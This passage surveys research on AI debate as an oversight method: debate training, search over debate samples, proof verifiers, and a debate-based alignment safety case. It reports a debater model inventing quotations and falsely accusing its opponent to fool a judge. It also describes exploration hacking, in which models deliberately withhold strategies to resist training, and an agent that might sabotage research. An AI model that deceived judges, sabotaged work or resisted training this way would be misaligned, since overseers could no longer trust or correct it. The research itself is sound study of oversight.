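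The results were worse with a judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes concurrent work on easier problems, in which Alice's accuracy rose while Bob learned to fool the judge with spurious criticism.

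### Searching a sample of the game

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used search as a cheap substitute for training. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions from a language model, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some tests, 20 rebuttals of each critique. A judge scored every debate. The group could then work backwards, favouring the critiques that lowered Alice's score most and the solutions that scored best against those critiques. With rebuttals, this took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question.

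This is close to backward induction, but it covers only a tiny part of the game. Suppose a solution has a refutation that the model produces once in 1,000 attempts. Fifty samples miss it about 95 per cent of the time, and the solution then looks unbeatable.

On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the critic's best statements instead of random ones did not measurably change accuracy, so the benefit seems to come from having a critic, whether or not it plays well. The main results come from only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment does not treat the null result as conclusive, because a better critic may matter more on harder questions or against a more heavily optimised Alice.

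### Failed training and training on proofs

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims. They used the QuALITY questions, and a stronger model judged the final sub-claims. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her sub-claims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

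They conclude that the protocol's incentives do not translate into strategies that this kind of training can learn, and that the problem is not just one of scale. The evidence for this is weak. Alice barely changed her behaviour from the untrained model's, so the experiment hardly tested what happens when she responds to the incentives. Most runs also used models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters. The one run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

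Other researchers train critics of mathematical proofs without an opponent. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that learns to list a proof's problems and match the scores of human experts, who gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for a fundamentally flawed one. *LeanPRM* (2026) replaces the experts with the proof checker Lean, which labelled every step of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language. Verifiers trained on these labels beat those trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks. Part of the gain may come from training on proofs instead of other kinds of solution.

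Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' scores on proofs but did not make them better at picking out correct final answers. They infer that current models often reward style or procedure instead of valid mathematics. All three projects are about checking. A good verifier could make a better judge or critic, but none of the projects tests a strategy against an opponent who adapts to it.

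### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate training. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research.

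They assume that training reaches an approximate *global equilibrium*, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, not that it finds a winning strategy. If Alice wins every debate at an exact global equilibrium, her strategy wins against every policy the equilibrium allows for Bob, because he would gain by switching to one that could beat her. At an approximate equilibrium, some other Bob may beat her, but only in a small share of debates. A *local* equilibrium only rules out large gains from small changes to the debaters, so a very different Bob might still beat her often.

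| Premise | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Some pair of models with realistic computing power plays at the equilibrium | A mathematical proof for the chosen protocol |
| Training has reached a local equilibrium | Further training brings little more reward, and the outputs look reasonable |
| Training can find the global equilibrium in a realistic time | Weak: algorithms can quickly solve games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not one |
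| Training did not stop short because the models avoided some strategies | None yet |

Theory can establish the first premise for some kinds of argument, and DeepMind's tests between versions of Alice and Bob are the kind of evidence needed for the second. The third is harder to support. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that training might get stuck in a local optimum, and that a model may know something from experience that it could defend only with an enormous tree of arguments.

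The last premise concerns *exploration hacking*, in which a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. For example, Alice and Bob might never use a good counterargument that they want to keep from people. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) showed that language models can resist training in this way. Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main threat to the argument but call that judgement mostly a hunch.

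The sketch allows for some errors because it covers settings where a few wrong answers cannot do great harm, and the developer keeps training the agent by debate while the agent is in use. A model that hides its best strategies could still make more errors than the argument allows, so the developer needs some way to detect this.

One test they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward drops sharply, Bob has found a weakness that the original training missed. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that her strategy is strong, but the new Bob may also have failed to explore. In the three-statement debate, an Alice who always says 0 would pass this test against any Bob who never tries replying 1.
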